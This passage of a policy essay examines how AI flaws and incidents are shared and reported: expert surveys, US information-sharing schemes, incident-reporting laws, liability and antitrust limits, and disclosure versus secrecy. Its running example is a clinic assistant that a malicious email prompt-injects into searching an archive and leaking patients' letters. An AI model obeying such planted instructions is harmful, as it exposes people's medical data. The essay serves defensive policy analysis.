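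Longpre and colleagues' broad definition of a flaw also suits privacy better. If a patient asks an innocent question and receives somebody else's diagnosis, no attack has occurred, so a database limited to AI security incidents would exclude the case, while a broad disclosure programme would accept it. The third recommendation also addresses the clinic's problem of having four possible recipients, though somebody would have to pay for the routing and keep a current list of who uses each model. No such list exists for models that anyone can download anonymously.

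### What experts expect

The strongest published support for sharing is a survey of expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, bias and discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that incident reporting and security information sharing would be effective, and 98% thought it technically feasible. Risk assessments before release had nearly as much support (70% to 86%), as did outside audits of models (62% to 87%).

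These figures don't show that sharing works. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would supervise them. But most existing arrangements in the United States are voluntary. Uuk and colleagues also chose the 27 measures partly because each had a plausible link to reducing risk, so widespread agreement is unsurprising. Only six respondents (7.9%) came from industry, which would have to do most of the work.

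The result is especially hard to apply here because privacy was not among the four risks, so an expert who thought sharing would help prevent leaks had no way to say so. The survey also treated incident reports, near misses and security threats as one measure, so it is unclear which part the experts valued. A respondent might have been thinking of a law that requires companies to report accidents, an exchange of attack methods between rivals, or both.

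### Sharing arrangements in the United States

The American government has announced several schemes since the start of 2025, but there is less activity than their names suggest. In January 2025 CISA (2025) published a playbook on AI security that sets out voluntary procedures for sharing information with the agency and its partners. It is for companies that supply, develop or adopt AI, so in principle it covers the clinic as well as the laboratories.

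An ISAC for AI would offer a permanent channel. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the Department of Homeland Security to set one up with two other federal offices, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to Nextgov/FCW, it was still in development in February 2026, when a CISA official said the government didn't want to duplicate what companies might already have. That caution is reasonable, but more than six months had passed since the plan came out.

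The department also had to replace CIPAC, a council in which officials and infrastructure companies had discussed threats. In February, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) urged the department to launch the planned successor, ANCHOR, and to explain how its protections would compare with CIPAC's. The new body, ANCHOR-CI, came without liability protection, so companies that speak frankly there have to find that protection elsewhere.

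Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury and other agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The clearinghouse opened in July 2026. The order describes its job as coordinating searches for software vulnerabilities, confirming what they find and distributing patches. The "AI" in its name refers mainly to the tools that find the vulnerabilities, and the clearinghouse is not a place to report flaws in AI. It would suit a weakness in the clinic's mail server better than a leak of memorised letters from the clinic's model, because such a leak has no patch to distribute.

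The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, and at launch the government had not said how it would protect sensitive data or work with CISA's existing programmes. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. State governments and companies have started similar schemes for flaws that AI discovers, according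 to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA, the agency with the most experience of running such exchanges, was "nowhere to be seen" in the plan, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

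The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. This is the closest the largest laboratories have come to a working exchange. However, the agreement concentrates on dangers to public safety and national security, so it probably wouldn't cover a routine leak of personal data. The uploader of the clinic's model also isn't a member.

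A newer proposal would be open to more organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (August 2026) invited comments on a draft by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and others. SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected, and publish lessons such as reusable tests and detection rules. The announcement promises "timely notification" but doesn't specify a number of days. Hugging Face's involvement is encouraging because the company could pass warnings to many of the uploaders and users that the laboratories' agreement doesn't reach.

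The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and other aviation staff report dangerous events in confidence. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and the US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. SAFE can promise confidentiality, but it can't stop a regulator or a patient from taking action against the clinic.

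| Arrangement | What it handles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's playbook | AI security incidents and threats | Voluntary guidance since January 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws, threats and capabilities at member companies | Signed; announced in March 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Threats to AI systems | In development in February 2026 |
| ANCHOR-CI | Talks between government and infrastructure companies | Founded without liability protection |
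| Gold Eagle | Flaws in software, and their patches | In operation since July 2026 |
| SAFE | AI security incidents and near misses | Draft published for comment in August 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | The government's dealings with AI companies and others | Announced in October 2026 |

### Laws that require incident reports

Voluntary schemes mostly attract organisations that already want to share. A legal duty can reach the others, but the new AI laws apply to few developers and mostly to extreme events.

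California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, with a limit of 72 hours.

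The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Bieringer and colleagues object that the Act defines incidents by the harm they cause and doesn't ask for details of their security causes. A regulator could therefore find out that a model had leaked data but not how to prevent another leak.

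Another American law, passed in 2022, sets a 72-hour limit for infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, whether or not the incidents involve AI. But the duty to report depends on a final rule, which the administration had delayed until May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

The AI laws mostly don't cover ordinary leaks, and none would require the clinic to report its twelve letters. If the clinic were in the EU, the GDPR would. It gives an organisation 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. With medical letters in a stranger's hands, the clinic would almost certainly have to do both. But a data protection regulator has no duty to warn other users of the same model, and the uploader might never hear about the incident.

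### Liability, competition law and personal data

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before sharing more than the law requires. A detailed report, like a published memorisation test, can become evidence in a lawsuit. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk by protecting companies from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of a cyberattack, provided they share them as the Act prescribes. It also exempts that sharing from antitrust law and requires companies to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

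Those protections now depend on short extensions. Congress extended them to January 2026 and then moved to extend them to the end of September, according to FDD. A further extension runs only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). A long renewal is deadlocked because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies can't easily plan a long-term exchange when the protections last only a few weeks or months at a time.

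This affects AI directly. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that the government's plans for sharing information about AI threats rely heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the 2015 law makes possible. The law would also cover only some AI flaws. A malicious email that steals letters looks like an ordinary cyberattack, but there is no attacker when a model reveals a diagnosis in answer to an innocent question, so a company that shared the details of that flaw would probably have less protection.

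Sharing information also raises competition law concerns, because rivals who talk regularly might go beyond exchanging technical warnings and make anticompetitive agreements. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

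That suit concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of flaws. The two American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust problems, because technical details of an attack reveal little about prices or business plans. Laboratories could easily defend sharing the exact text of a malicious email on that reasoning, but would find it much harder to defend discussing which capabilities to delay. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers capabilities as well as flaws. Laboratories could reduce the antitrust risk by discussing the two separately and having an independent body pass on the technical reports.

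A more practical problem is that evidence of a leak can contain personal data. The best evidence that an assistant leaked a letter is the letter itself, and a log of the attack may also contain the stranger's address, earlier messages from other patients and whatever else was in the model's prompt. If the clinic sent the full log to an exchange with 200 members, it would create 200 more copies of that data.

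The clinic can often share the attack without the data. It could send the malicious paragraph, the steps the assistant took and the number of letters leaked, then replace the letters with invented ones and check that the attack still works. Bieringer and colleagues also mention synthetic data and differential privacy as ways to share sensitive examples, though they know of no work that has used either to reproduce AI security incidents. Memorised text is harder to handle, because testing with invented letters can't show what the model learned from the real ones. An independent body might have to inspect that evidence at the clinic and publish only its conclusion.

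### Whether secrecy would be safer

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how the system worked. Hall and colleagues trace how this became a general principle, often summed up as a rejection of "security by obscurity". The principle is relevant to an objection AI developers could raise, that publishing attacks on models nobody can fix simply helps attackers. Security specialists have heard versions of this objection for well over a century.

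They accept that a system with a secret design may take longer to break than an equally well-defended system with a public one. But they object to relying on secrecy, because attackers can still find a hidden flaw, while other people can't learn how to avoid it. Companies may also do nothing until someone proves that a danger is real. In the 2000s, AOL and Netflix published supposedly anonymous records of their customers' searches and film ratings, although specialists had already raised doubts about such methods of anonymising data. Organisations became more careful only after people had identified individual customers from the records.

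Hall and colleagues argue from history and don't measure how much harm disclosure causes or prevents. They also mention that some writers think AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because in both AI and biology a weakness can be very hard to fix once people know about it. This comparison favours secrecy, since a researcher who discovered how to make a virus more dangerous would not normally publish the method after 90 days.

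The comparison with biology is convincing for a technique that helps someone use a model to build a weapon, but it is weaker for prompt injection, which an attacker can practise on a public model without a laboratory. Outside researchers and competition participants have found thousands of working attacks, so keeping one more secret does little to delay attackers. Secrecy would also leave operators such as the clinic believing that a model is safe enough to search every letter.

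How much detail the finder shares can depend on what defenders can do with it. If operators are warned that emails can make a certain assistant search the archive, they can restrict the search, and a capable attacker would guess the flaw anyway. The exact wording of a reliable attack helps developers test their models but gives most operators little more to act on, so the finder could send it to developers first and publish it later. If the flaw exposes memorised personal data, the finder should never publish the text itself, because doing so would cause the patient the harm that the report was supposed to prevent.
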